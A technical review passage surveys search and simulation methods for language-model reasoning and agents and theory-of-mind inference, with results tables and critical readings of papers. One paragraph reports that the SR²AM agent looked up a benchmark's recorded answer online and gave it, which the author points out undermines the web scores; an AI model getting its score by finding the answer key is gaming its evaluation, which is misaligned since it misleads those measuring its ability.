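*DeepSeek-R1* lists MCTS among its failures too. Chess has a limited set of moves in each position, but the number of possible continuations of a text grows exponentially with its length. The developers also found it hard to train a network to judge unfinished answers, and a network that judges them badly misdirects every step of the search. This evidence comes from one laboratory's early attempts, and its later training method made such attempts less necessary. The survey by Wei and colleagues similarly concludes that search works best when a program can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics and coding, where MCTS methods often report gains of 10% to 40% over a single attempt.

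### Newer ways to search

A search with a small budget may not finish a single answer. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (2026), using small Llama models on Math500, a set of 500 harder math problems. With an 8-billion-parameter model and 3,000 tokens per problem, an MCTS method reached no answer on 74% of the problems. With 10,000 tokens, that fell to 31%. The method uses its early rollouts to collect estimates, which are mostly noise until it has completed enough rollouts.

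Mahila and colleagues found the opposite fault in a method that merges branches with similar meanings. With a limit of 3,000 tokens, the method reached an answer on 67% of the problems. But even with a limit of 10,000, it used only about 2,000 on average, because it had permanently discarded so many branches that it had none left to explore.

Much of the branching is unnecessary. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) has a language model judge, before each expansion, whether the next step is worth exploring in several ways. If it isn't, as when the step only adds two known numbers, the search takes the step without branching. On GSM8K and Math500, this cut tokens, model calls and running time by 75% to 85% for RAP and two other search methods, often with little or no loss of accuracy.

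Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, removed the separate judge and used the probabilities that the language model already computes when it writes. Their search always expands the state with the lowest value of

cost(s) = g(s) / π(s)

where g(s) is the number of steps taken to reach s and π(s) is the probability that the model would write exactly those steps. A four-step solution with a probability of 0.1 has a cost of 40. The search is certain to reach a finished answer within that many expansions if the solution is in the tree it has sampled. With a fixed number of queries on Blocksworld, PrOntoQA and array sorting, the method did as well as or better than the other search methods they tried. The guarantee covers finished answers, including wrong ones, and it is useless if the model considers the right steps very unlikely.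 In that case the bound may be in the millions.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, identify another inefficiency in the UCT formula, which counts visits to each branch separately even though two branches may carry out the same strategy in different words. In one of their examples, the search had explored a substitution method eight times. A reworded version and a different method had one visit each, so UCT gave both the same exploration bonus. They prove, in a simplified setting, that if every inferior strategy comes in m versions, counting the versions separately eventually wastes m times as much effort on inferior choices as counting them together.

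Their remedy uses the language model's internal activations to estimate how familiar a line of reasoning is. Each time a pattern of activations appears, the system pairs it with a new list of random coin flips, written as +1 or −1, and trains a small extra network to predict them. Because the flips are unpredictable, the network's best option is to output the average of the lists paired with that pattern. The average square of its outputs is 1 after one appearance, about 1/4 after four, and about 1/n after n. Similar patterns produce similar outputs, so a reworded version of a familiar strategy gets a high estimated count the first time it appears.

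The experiments also show how much plain MCTS depends on the model it searches with. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition math problems, for models that had only imitated worked solutions and for models that had also learned by trial and error:

| Model | One attempt | Standard MCTS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | 10.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trial and error | 21.6% | 27.5% |
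| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 30.5% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trial and error | 52.0% | 59.7% |

For both models, search helped more after trial-and-error training, so in this case training didn't make search redundant. Using the new counts in both training and search raised the results further, to 32.8% and 66.5%, compared with 27.8% and 62.1% when both used standard MCTS. But the search rewarded answers that agreed with the majority, and the table compares it with single attempts. Without a result for plain voting, it's unclear how much of the gain came from the tree search rather than from voting.

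The approach that takes the least compute keeps the language model out of the search. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) had a language model write two functions, one that lists every state reachable in a single move and one that checks whether a state meets the goal. After a person helped correct the code, an ordinary search program used them to solve every problem in four domains. In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues replaced that person's feedback with automatic tests, much like those Lehrach and colleagues used to repair game programs. In the 24 Game, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, such a test can catch a faulty goal check that accepts a state with 24 and a leftover 1.

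In five domains, including Blocksworld and PrOntoQA, most of the models wrote code that solved every problem in at least one of five trials. According to VentureBeat's *AutoToS makes LLM planning fast, accurate and inexpensive*, an earlier search method would have called GPT-4 about 100,000 times for 1,362 puzzles from the 24 Game. AutoToS needed 2.2 calls on average to write its functions, and an ordinary search then solved all the puzzles in under two seconds.

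This works only if somebody can define the moves and the goal exactly and there are few enough states for an ordinary search. Blocksworld and PrOntoQA, two of the three tasks on which Hao and colleagues tested RAP, meet both conditions, so the language model doesn't need to predict states during the search on either task.

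## Deciding when to simulate and how to use the result

When an ordinary search program can't do the job, an agent may need to run simulations with a language model or a video generator. These simulations are slow and can be wrong, so the agent has to decide when to run one, how many steps to simulate, and how much to trust the result.

Suppose Ana's robot has to carry a full cup of tea past a chair. Squeezing through the gap has a penalty of 1, and going around the table has a penalty of 3. There is a 30% chance that the robot would spill the tea in the gap, which adds a penalty of 10. Without a simulation, the average penalty for using the gap is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, so the robot should go around. A perfect simulation would let it use the gap when that was safe and go around otherwise, for an average penalty of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6. Simulating is worthwhile if it adds a penalty of less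 than 3 − 1.6 = 1.4.

If the simulator is right only 80% of the time, acting on its predictions gives an average loss of 2.36, so a simulation is worth at most 0.64. If it is right less than about 63% of the time, acting on its predictions is worse than ignoring them. A robot that updated its beliefs correctly would then go around the table whatever the simulator predicted, and would lose only the time spent simulating. Trusting a bad prediction or misreading a good one leads to bigger losses. If the cup had a lid, even a perfect simulation would be worthless, because it couldn't change the robot's choice.

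### Agents with an accurate simulator

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine vision-language models decide when to simulate and how to use the result. The models had four tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding a target in a 3D home, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto targets in the puzzle game Sokoban. On each turn, a model could either act or try up to three actions in a simulator. The simulator was a copy of the task environment in its current state, so simulator errors can't explain the models' failures.

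Each model did the tasks with the simulator hidden, with it optional, and with it compulsory. The last column shows how often a model used the optional simulator at least once in an episode.

| Model | Hidden | Optional | Compulsory | Episodes with optional use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
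| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

The optional simulator lowered the success rates of six models by 4 to 8 points, although the paper's abstract gives the worst loss as 5%. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, by 1 and 2 points. GPT-5 succeeded with the simulator but failed without it in 9.4% of episodes, and the reverse happened in 8.5%, so its small gain could easily be due to chance.

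In the 3D home, Qwen2.5-VL 72B used the simulator in about 0.3% of episodes, but the model's results changed in 31% of all episodes, about equally often for better and for worse. Random variation or the longer instructions, rather than the simulator, must have caused nearly all of those changes.

The compulsory simulator hurt performance more, partly because each simulation counted toward the limit of 15 turns per episode. GPT-4o-mini ran an average of 12.3 simulations in 14.4 turns, which left it about two turns to act. This part of the experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of using the simulator badly from the effect of having too few turns left.

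Qian and colleagues also gave the models questions about images, with the video generator Wan 2.1 as the simulator. Five of the nine models called it in fewer than 1% of cases, and GPT-5 never did. Average accuracy changed by at most one point. Wan 2.1 sometimes produced flawed images, so avoiding it may have been reasonable.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers examined 60 cases by hand and had GPT-4o label the rest. They report that models misused about 15% of simulations, and they group the errors into three types:

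- *Input.* The model simulates when it doesn't need to, fails to simulate when it should, or asks for something too vague.
- *Meaning.* The model misreads the result, or takes an ambiguous result as support for what it already believed.
- *Action.* The model doesn't turn the result into progress. It may repeat the same moves or keep making new plans.

Models often simulated a single guess to confirm it, when comparing several possibilities would have been more useful. WebDreamer, a web agent that predicts pages before clicking, avoids this because its software simulates several candidate actions at every step. The instructions may also have encouraged models to discount good results by describing the simulator as "predictive, not authoritative", even for the tasks where it was an exact copy.

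Episodes with more simulations failed more often. The extra simulations may not have caused the failures, since a model stuck on a hard problem is also likely to simulate more.

### Rewarding useful simulations

Training can teach a model to use a simulator better. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Imagination*, gave the vision-language model Qwen3-VL 8B a simulator that draws a scene from a new viewpoint. To answer a question about a room's layout, for example, the model can have the simulator draw what the camera would show after turning left. Simply connecting the two could lower the model's scores.

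The researchers then trained the model by trial and error in two phases. In the first, it earned a small bonus for calling the simulator, so that it would learn how to do so before settling into answering directly. In the second, the reward also depended on

Δ = (score with the simulator allowed) − (score when answering directly)

The reward increased when Δ was positive and decreased when it was negative. After training, accuracy on MMSI-Bench, one of the image-question sets Qian and colleagues used, rose from 29.8% to 38.8%. This compares the trained model with the original, so some of the gain may come from practice on the 6,000 training questions rather than from better use of the simulator.

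Zhu and colleagues found that giving the bonus only for improvements could make the model stop using the simulator, while giving it for every use could make the model simulate too much. *Einstein World Models* (2026) suggests a penalty of λM/B, where M is the number of simulator calls, B is the number allowed, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each call then has to improve the answer by enough to outweigh the penalty it adds, as in the tea example.

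### SR²AM: a configurator, a planner and an actor

Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, trained a language model to make the decision and run the simulation itself. Their system, SR²AM, answers questions in mathematics, science, data analysis and web research with the help of a search engine, a web browser and a Python interpreter. They write the probability of its next action as

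p(a|ŝ) = Σ p_actor(a|ŝ,c) p_planner(c|ŝ,u) p_configurator(u|ŝ)

Here ŝ is the model's estimate of the current situation. Reading from the right, the *configurator* makes a decision u, such as whether to write a new plan, continue an old one or skip planning. The *planner* writes a plan c, which alternates between actions and the states they should lead to. The *actor* does the detailed reasoning and chooses the action a. The sum covers all possible decisions and plans, but in practice the model writes only one of each. All three parts are passages in one language model's chain of thought, so the world model consists of the outcomes the language model writes into its plans.

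To create training data for the main version, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 solve problems and kept the solutions with correct answers. The same model then went through each solution, marked the steps that needed a plan, and added the plans to the original reasoning. This produced 10,787 examples. For web research, where results are hard to predict, plans could cover at most two steps.

DeepSeek-V3.2 had access to the whole solution while writing the plans, so it could take outcomes from the solution instead of predicting them. SR²AM has to predict them without the solution. The flight-recommendation models trained on correct choices had a similar problem.

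After imitating these examples, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned by trial and error. A correct answer earned 1 point in the right format and 0.8 in the wrong format, while a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.2. The reward didn't depend on whether the predicted states occurred, and it didn't directly penalize planning.

SR²AM averaged 71.3% on 11 benchmarks. The table compares it with other agents and with two models that used the same tools without this training:

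| System | Parameters | Average score | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR²AM | 30B | 71.3% | 5,518 |
| MiroThinker-v1.5 | 30B | 74.2% | 11,295 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 30B | 60.6% | 7,432 |
| ASearcher | 32B | 59.2% | 116,753 |
| WebSailor | 32B | 51.8% | 1,055 |
| Qwen3 with tools | 30B | 53.1% | 5,410 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools | 685B | 73.2% | 3,012 |

SR²AM used 25.8% to 95.3% fewer reasoning tokens than MiroThinker, Tongyi-DeepResearch and ASearcher, the strongest agents of similar size. That range excludes weaker agents such as WebSailor, which used far fewer tokens than SR²AM. DeepSeek-V3.2, which supplied the training examples, scored higher than SR²AM with 45% fewer tokens, although it is a much larger model. SR²AM may therefore have learned to reason with fewer tokens partly by imitating DeepSeek-V3.2.

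One of the paper's examples raises a different doubt about the web scores, because SR²AM found the benchmark's answer online. The question was how many nonnative crocodiles people found in Florida from 2000 through 2020. SR²AM counted seven, then planned a search for records it might have missed. The search led to a page that listed the benchmark's recorded answer, six, and SR²AM gave that answer. Deng and colleagues nevertheless present this as successful verification.

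### How much the plans contribute

The researchers tested each part of SR²AM by changing the training examples and repeating the imitation stage. The last row shows the full version with trial-and-error training added.

| Training examples | Score | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 66.6% | 4,925 |
| Plans only, without free-form reasoning | 46.8% | 1,188 |
| Plans as plain text, without the state-action-state structure | 65.2% | 4,602 |
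| A plan at every step | 65.2% | 5,451 |
| No limit on plan length for web research | 65.3% | 4,829 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2's original reasoning, without added plans | 65.3% | 3,844 |
| Full version plus trial and error | 72.8% | 5,414 |

Removing the free-form reasoning lowered performance by 19.8 points, so the plans can't replace it. Performance fell by only 1.4 points without the plans' structure, the part that most resembles an explicit world model.

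A difference of 1.4 points could easily be noise. Each score comes from running 330 questions three times. If all 990 runs were independent, a score of 66% would have a standard error of √(0.66 × 0.34 / 990) = 1.5 points, and the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 2.1 points. The true figure could be higher, because three runs of one question provide less information than runs of three different questions, or lower, because both versions answered the same questions. The published averages aren't enough to determine whether the difference is noise.

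Four of the changes lowered the score by 1.3 or 1.4 points. All four comparisons use the same 66.6% score for the full version, so they are not independent evidence that every part helps. If luck raised that score by 1.4 points, all four differences would disappear.

The test measures the benefit of writing predictions in a fixed format. That benefit seems to be small, and adding the plans increased token use by 28% compared with the original reasoning. Even a precise version of the test wouldn't show whether prediction itself helps, because DeepSeek-V3.2's original reasoning probably contains many predictions in ordinary sentences, and these remain when the plans lose their structure.

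The structure might still help a model learn more from trial and error. At 30 billion parameters, Deng and colleagues report trial-and-error results only for the full version, so those results don't show whether the structure helps. They did compare an earlier 8-billion-parameter version with a plain Qwen3 8B. After 400 steps of trial-and-error training, the earlier version scored 56.2% and used 34% fewer tokens than the plain model, which scored 47.6%. The plain model increasingly ran out of room for its reasoning, in up to 22.4% of attempts.

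However, the 8B version of SR²AM was first trained on 4,845 worked examples made with OpenAI's o4-mini, and the plain model was not. The 8.6-point gap therefore reflects both the structure and this extra training. In a separate test, both structured and unstructured models were trained on examples based on o4-mini, without trial-and-error training afterward. The models trained on structured examples scored 1.2 to 3.5 points higher. This comparison is fairer, but GPT-4.1 reconstructed the reasoning for the unstructured examples from o4-mini's actions, so the quality of the reasoning may also have differed.

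### Learning the form of a prediction

Deng and colleagues didn't check whether SR²AM's predicted states were accurate. A model can learn to write plans that look right without learning to predict. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this problem the *format-capability gap* in *Internalizing the Future*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to write what it expected to happen, and its chance of success, before acting. On seven sets of search questions, a model that learned this format only from a final round of examples averaged 37.4%, slightly less than the 38.2% for a model that didn't predict.

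The researchers then added predictions to the much larger set of agent records that the model studied at an earlier stage of training. After that, learning the format helped, with an average of 41.8% compared with 39.9% without it. During trial-and-error training, they also rewarded predictions that came true and confidence that matched the outcome. The confidence reward was

R = I − (q − I)²

where q is the stated probability of success and I is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that says 80% earns 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails. If it had said 30% before failing, it would have lost only 0.09.

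The full method reached 50.6%. After ordinary trial-and-error training, the model that used the prediction format alone scored 47.0%, compared with 46.1% for the model that didn't predict. The early disadvantage was small and didn't last, so the gain from the earlier training and the added rewards is stronger evidence for the method.

### Choosing how far ahead to look

Trial-and-error training made SR²AM's plans longer but only slightly more frequent. The average plan grew by 22.8%, while the share of turns with a plan rose by 2 percentage points, to 86.4%. Even after training, the configurator chose a plan of two or more steps on only 14.9% of turns.

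In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train an agent to directly choose how many steps, K, to imagine before each action. A small layer added to the language model chooses K from the current state, and K can be zero. At each imagined step, the agent proposes an action and a separately trained text world model predicts the result. The agent then uses the imagined sequence to choose a real action.

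Nobody has labeled the best K for each situation, so the researchers estimate it from expert demonstrations. For each K, they measure how likely the agent is to choose the expert's action a* after seeing the imagined sequence τ_K, and subtract a charge λ for each step:

K* = argmax over K of [log p(a*|s,τ_K) − λK]

Suppose the log probability is −1.2 with no imagined steps, −0.5 with one and −0.4 with two. With a penalty of λ = 0.2 per step, the totals are −1.2, −0.7 and −0.8, so the label is one step. The second step raises the log probability by only 0.1, which is less than the penalty.

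These labels are flawed because the imagined sequences follow the expert's actions, so even a one-step sequence reveals the action the agent is supposed to choose. This probably makes looking ahead seem more useful than it is. A later stage of trial-and-error training can correct this, because it rewards success in the real task and still penalizes each imagined step.

That later stage of trial-and-error training was essential to the method's performance. With Qwen3 8B, the full method solved 88.6% of tasks in ALFWorld, a household text game, compared with 82.1% for the best alternative in the main comparison. Without this training, it solved 71.4%, barely more than the 70.7% solved by an agent that only imitated experts.

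When the agent always imagined the same number of steps, K, its success rate peaked at a moderate K and then fell, while the computation required kept rising. The world model's predictions also became less accurate with each step. The adaptive agent succeeded more often than these fixed versions and used much less computation. It also beat agents that chose K at random, so the benefit came from matching K to the situation and not just from varying it.

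A version that didn't train the agent also did well in these tests, solving 41.4% of ALFWorld tasks compared with 28.6% for RAP, the tree-search method. It did much worse when Zhang and colleagues tested it against their self-evolving world model. In seven of eight combinations of game, language model and agent type, it did worse than an agent with no world model, with success falling from 50.0% to 30.6% in one case. This is probably because Liu and colleagues had trained their world model on the games, while the later test used an untrained one, and choosing a sensible number of steps doesn't help much if the first predicted step is wrong.

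An agent can also protect itself by ignoring doubtful predictions. In the self-evolving system, hiding low-confidence predictions instead of showing every prediction raised success by 1.1 to 7.5 points in all eight combinations. The method depends on confident predictions usually being right, and Zhang and colleagues caution that this can vary between environments and models.

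## Inferring what other agents believe and want

Ana puts her cup in the cupboard and leaves the kitchen. While she is out, her housemate Ben moves the cup to the dishwasher, and a robot watches him do it. When Ana comes back for her cup, she will go to the cupboard. To predict that, the robot has to track Ana's belief separately from its own. If it used its own belief, it would expect her to go to the dishwasher.

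The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tested young children with stories of this kind in 1983. A false belief makes a good test of theory of mind because, when Ana's belief is true, anyone who knows where the cup is can predict where she will look without considering what she believes.

The robot can track Ana's belief with the same update it uses for its own, as long as it leaves out everything she couldn't observe. In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with PIP-ToM, a system that keeps a separate record of what each person saw, heard and did. They used variations of 50 short stories. When an object moved without a character's knowledge, adding the separate records raised accuracy on questions about the character's belief from 22% to 99%. Both versions always identified the object's real location. The records also keep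 hearsay apart from fact. If Ben tells Ana that the cup is in the dishwasher, her record shows only that Ben said so.

### Running a planner backwards

Often the robot doesn't know what Ana has seen, and it can never see what she wants. It has to work both out from what she does. An ordinary planner starts from a goal and a belief and produces actions. Inverse planning reverses this with Bayes' rule:

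P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) P(goal, belief)

The last term is the prior, the probability of each combination of goal and belief before Ana acts. The planner supplies the term before it, the likelihood, which is the probability that someone with that goal and belief would act as she did.

Suppose Ana walks to the dishwasher, where the robot knows she keeps her plates. Before she moved, the robot assigned a probability of 0.6 to her wanting the cup and 0.4 to her wanting a plate. Its probabilities for where she would think the cup was, if she wanted it, were 0.7 for the cupboard and 0.3 for the dishwasher.

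| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of walking to the dishwasher | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the cup, thinks it's in the cupboard | 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.07 |
| Wants the cup, thinks it's in the dishwasher | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.162 | 0.29 |
| Wants a plate | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.360 | 0.64 |

The products add up to 0.564, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors. Ana's walk lowers the probability that she wants the cup from 0.60 to 0.36. But if she does want it, the probability that she thinks it's in the dishwasher rises from 0.30 to 0.79. The robot has to infer the goal and the belief together, because what the walk implies about her belief depends on her goal.

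Now suppose the cup isn't in the dishwasher. Ana opens the door, sees a rack of clean plates, and closes the door without taking anything. Someone who wanted a plate might do that 5% of the time, and someone who wanted the cup 95% of the time. The probability that she wants the cup rises from 0.36 to 0.92.

The likelihoods of 0.1 and 0.9 come from a *noisily rational* planner, which usually picks the best action but sometimes picks a worse one. The standard rule is

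P(a | goal, belief) ∝ exp(β Q(a))

where Q(a) is the expected return of action a, given the goal and belief, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Suppose Ana wants the cup and thinks it's in the cupboard, so that walking to the cupboard has an expected return 2.2 higher than walking to the dishwasher. With β = 1, the cupboard is e^2.2 ≈ 9 times as likely, which gives 0.9 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, the likelihoods are 0.75 and 0.25, and the three posteriors become 0.19, 0.25 and 0.56. With β = 0, Ana acts at random and the robot learns nothing from watching her. A perfectly rational planner would be worse in a different way. It would give the first hypothesis a likelihood of zero, so one absent-minded step by Ana would make the robot rule out the truth for good.

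### Do people reason this way?

Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed inverse planning in 2009 as an account of how people understand one another's actions. In 2017, with Julian Jara-Ettinger, they applied it to beliefs and desires together. Participants watched a student who couldn't see every food truck from the start cross a campus to choose one for lunch, then rated what the student had believed and wanted. If the student walks past one truck, looks around the corner at a second and comes back to the first, an observer may conclude that the student was hoping to find a third.

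*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) says that models in this tradition make precise, quantitative predictions of people's judgments. But a researcher had to write each model by hand, including the map, the trucks and the possible goals.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, automated most of that work. Their system, LIRAS, has four steps:

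1. A language model reads the instructions and writes the rules of the environment in the planning language PDDL.
2. It writes an agent model, which lists the possible goals, beliefs and costs, and what the agent can see.
3. It converts each video frame into a symbolic state, one grid square at a time, and the software works out which action links each state to the next.
4. An inverse planner computes the posterior.

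The language model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model from Google. The table shows how closely each method's answers correlated with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. In the astronaut task, an astronaut crosses colored terrain to pick up packages, and the observer judges how hard each terrain is to cross and how much the astronaut values each package.

| Judgment | Gemini alone | LIRAS without the inverse planner | OpenAI's o3 | LIRAS |
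|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, belief | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Food trucks, desire | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Astronaut, value of packages | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut, cost of terrain | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

In the second column, Gemini wrote the same environment and agent models but had to draw the conclusions itself, and it did about as badly as with no models. So for a weak language model, nearly all the benefit came from running the planner, not from describing the agent.

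The case against o3 is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, LIRAS did better in every domain, but o3 scored slightly higher on judging how hard terrain is to cross and on two of five maze tasks. o3's results were less consistent, however. In one maze variant, a key opens every door of its color instead of just one. In one example of this variant, people and LIRAS judged two of the gems about equally likely to be the player's target, while o3 still favored one of them. These tasks also suit a planner, because they take place on small grids and the instructions state every rule.

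### Using a language model as the planner

A house has too many objects and actions for a planner to compute Q quickly under every hypothesis, so *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu et al., 2024) used a language model to estimate the likelihoods.

The paper's benchmark has 134 videos of simulated people searching homes for everyday objects, with text describing the rooms and actions. Each of its 600 questions has two possible answers, and half are about beliefs and half about goals. In one example, Emily walks past a wine glass without taking it and may be heading for a microwave with a cupcake inside, so she is more likely to want the cupcake than the glass.

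The method, BIP-ALM, works as follows:

1. It turns the video and text into a list of facts for each moment, such as "the apple is in the fridge", and a list of actions.
2. It turns the two answers into two hypotheses, each with a goal and a belief.
3. It estimates what the person believed at each earlier step from what they could see.
4. A small language model gives the probability of each action under each hypothesis. The system multiplies these together with the probability of the final belief, and picks the hypothesis with the larger product.

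People answered 93.0% of the questions correctly, BIP-ALM 76.7%, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, 44.0%. GPT-4V answered 94% of the short-term questions correctly when the person had a true belief, but only 13% when the belief was false. Guessing would have given 50%, so GPT-4V was usually reporting where the object was instead of where the person thought it was. It was right only 4% of the time when someone opened a container and closed it empty-handed, as Ana did with the dishwasher. BIP-ALM scored 68% and 72%, respectively, on these two harder types.

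Training data doesn't seem to explain the gap between BIP-ALM and GPT-4V, although only BIP-ALM's language model had trained on records of 1,000 similar videos. A video model that Jin and colleagues trained on the same data did no better than chance, and BIP-ALM beat GPT-4 even when it used small models without that training. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) extends the approach by using a small trained model to guide much larger ones.

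### Building the agent model automatically

BIP-ALM handles one person at a time. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) introduced a successor, LIMP, for scenes with several people, who may help or hinder each other. Neither method transfers well. In a comparison by Liao and colleagues that used GPT-4o as the language model, LIMP scored 76.6% on its own benchmark and 55.3% on MMToM-QA. BIP-ALM scored 35.3% on LIMP's benchmark.

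Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, had the language model choose the structure as well. AutoToM starts with the fewest hidden variables that could answer the question, proposes a few values for each, and estimates the probabilities that link them. It then gives the model a score,

U = −H − C

where H is the entropy of the answer, which is zero when the answer is certain, and C is a small charge for each hidden variable. If the score is too low, AutoToM adds another variable or includes an earlier moment.

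In one story, a florist named Kavya has seen a batch of fresh roses. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. AutoToM has to infer whether she thinks the roses are fresh. Its first model includes only the state, her observation and her belief, and gives a probability of 0.50. The score is the negative entropy (−ln 2 = −0.693) minus a penalty of 0.04, which gives −0.733. This is below the threshold of −0.693, so AutoToM adds her goal and action. The expanded model shows that she thinks the roses are fresh, because a florist who wanted a beautiful bouquet wouldn't use roses that she knew were damaged.

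On five benchmarks, AutoToM averaged 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 82.7% when researchers specified the model structure by hand. AutoToM scores candidate models by confidence, not accuracy, so it will accept a simple model that is confidently wrong. Zhang and colleagues also report that it sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses or misses an important variable.

### Writing down who knows what

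*Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does not use an inverse planner. Instead, one language model rewrites a story as a series of steps, each listing the state of the environment and what every character observes and does, including relevant mental states. A second model is then given both the story and this record to answer questions.

The record improved results in 30 of 35 combinations of model and test. On FANToM, where a model must answer every question about a conversation correctly, OpenAI's o1 rose from 41.5% to 62.3%. The paper's headline figure of 51% for this result is a relative improvement. A bulleted list worked about as well as the original computer-readable format, so the benefit seems to come from stating the information. Records written by a weaker model also helped: on a set of reworded false-belief stories, o1 scored 83.5% alone and 94.3% with records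 from o3-mini.

The average gain was 11.1 points on FANToM but only 3.0 on MMToM-QA. That difference makes sense, because a list of who saw what is enough to answer most questions about beliefs, whereas inferring a goal also requires working out what a person with that goal would have done.

Zhou and colleagues also used such records to look ahead. Before an agent speaks or acts, a model predicts how the others might respond, and the agent revises its action. In simulated negotiations and other social tasks, this improved results for most pairings of agent and predictor, by up to 18%, but worsened them for a few.

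### How newer models do without help

Much of this evidence comes from tests of language models from 2023 to 2025, and newer models need less help. Liao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, alone and with their system PIP-ToM, which adds its separate records to a model-based method like AutoToM. PIP-ToM raises a hypothesis's score when a person's record supports the hypothesis, lowers the score when the record contradicts the hypothesis, and otherwise leaves the score unchanged.

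| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with PIP-ToM | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with PIP-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA, beliefs | 55.7% | 99.7% | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| MMToM-QA, goals | 32.3% | 90.3% | 49.7% | 91.3% |
| MuMA-ToM, social scenes | 63.6% | 92.6% | 85.4% | 94.6% |
| Hi-ToM, nested beliefs | 50.0% | 95.0% | 87.0% | 95.5% |

PIP-ToM's benefit on nested beliefs, such as what Ana thinks Ben thinks, shrank from 45 points with GPT-4o to 8.5 with GPT-5.4. The benefit has almost disappeared on simple beliefs but is still large on goals, where GPT-5.4 alone did no better than a coin toss and people scored 88.5%. Some of PIP-ToM's advantage may come from its input, a prepared record of the events in each video.

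The near-perfect belief score is also weaker evidence that the model can infer beliefs than it seems. In 200 of the 300 belief questions, a person is about to open a container, and the correct answer is always that they think the object is inside. A model could answer all of these correctly by assuming that people open containers where they expect to find things, without tracking what the person has seen. The goal questions are harder to answer with a single rule, which may be why GPT-5.4's scores on them still differ from people's.

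### From beliefs to behavior

A robot usually needs to infer what a person believes so that it can predict what they will do. Models that infer the belief correctly can still fail to predict the action. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 1,147 two-sentence stories in which someone lacks a key fact. In one, a can of Pringles has moldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary is aware of the mold, whether she will pay for the can or report the mold, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

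| Model | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on each question. The models correctly identified what a character believed, but then predicted the character's action from the true state of the world. In one story, a woman carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, concluded that her neighbor would keep away and call animal control, although the neighbor had no way of knowing about the snake.

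Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness often helped much more than asking it to think step by step. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to 96.9% on behavior and 84.1% on judgment, while GPT-4o rose to 82.8% on behavior but only 42.2% on judgment. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found a similar pattern in small open models. A reminder raised Llama 3.1 8B's behavior score from 28.9% to 63.2%. Giving it worked examples instead raised that score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%, so measuring only one can miss a decline in the other.

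The awareness scores on *SimpleToM* are open to the same doubt as the belief scores on MMToM-QA, because the character is unaware in every story and a model that always answers "no" gets full marks. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on awareness and the larger 3B version only 62.1%, which looks more like a bias toward answering "no" than an understanding of what people know. Models may therefore score higher on awareness than on predicting behavior partly because the awareness question is easier.

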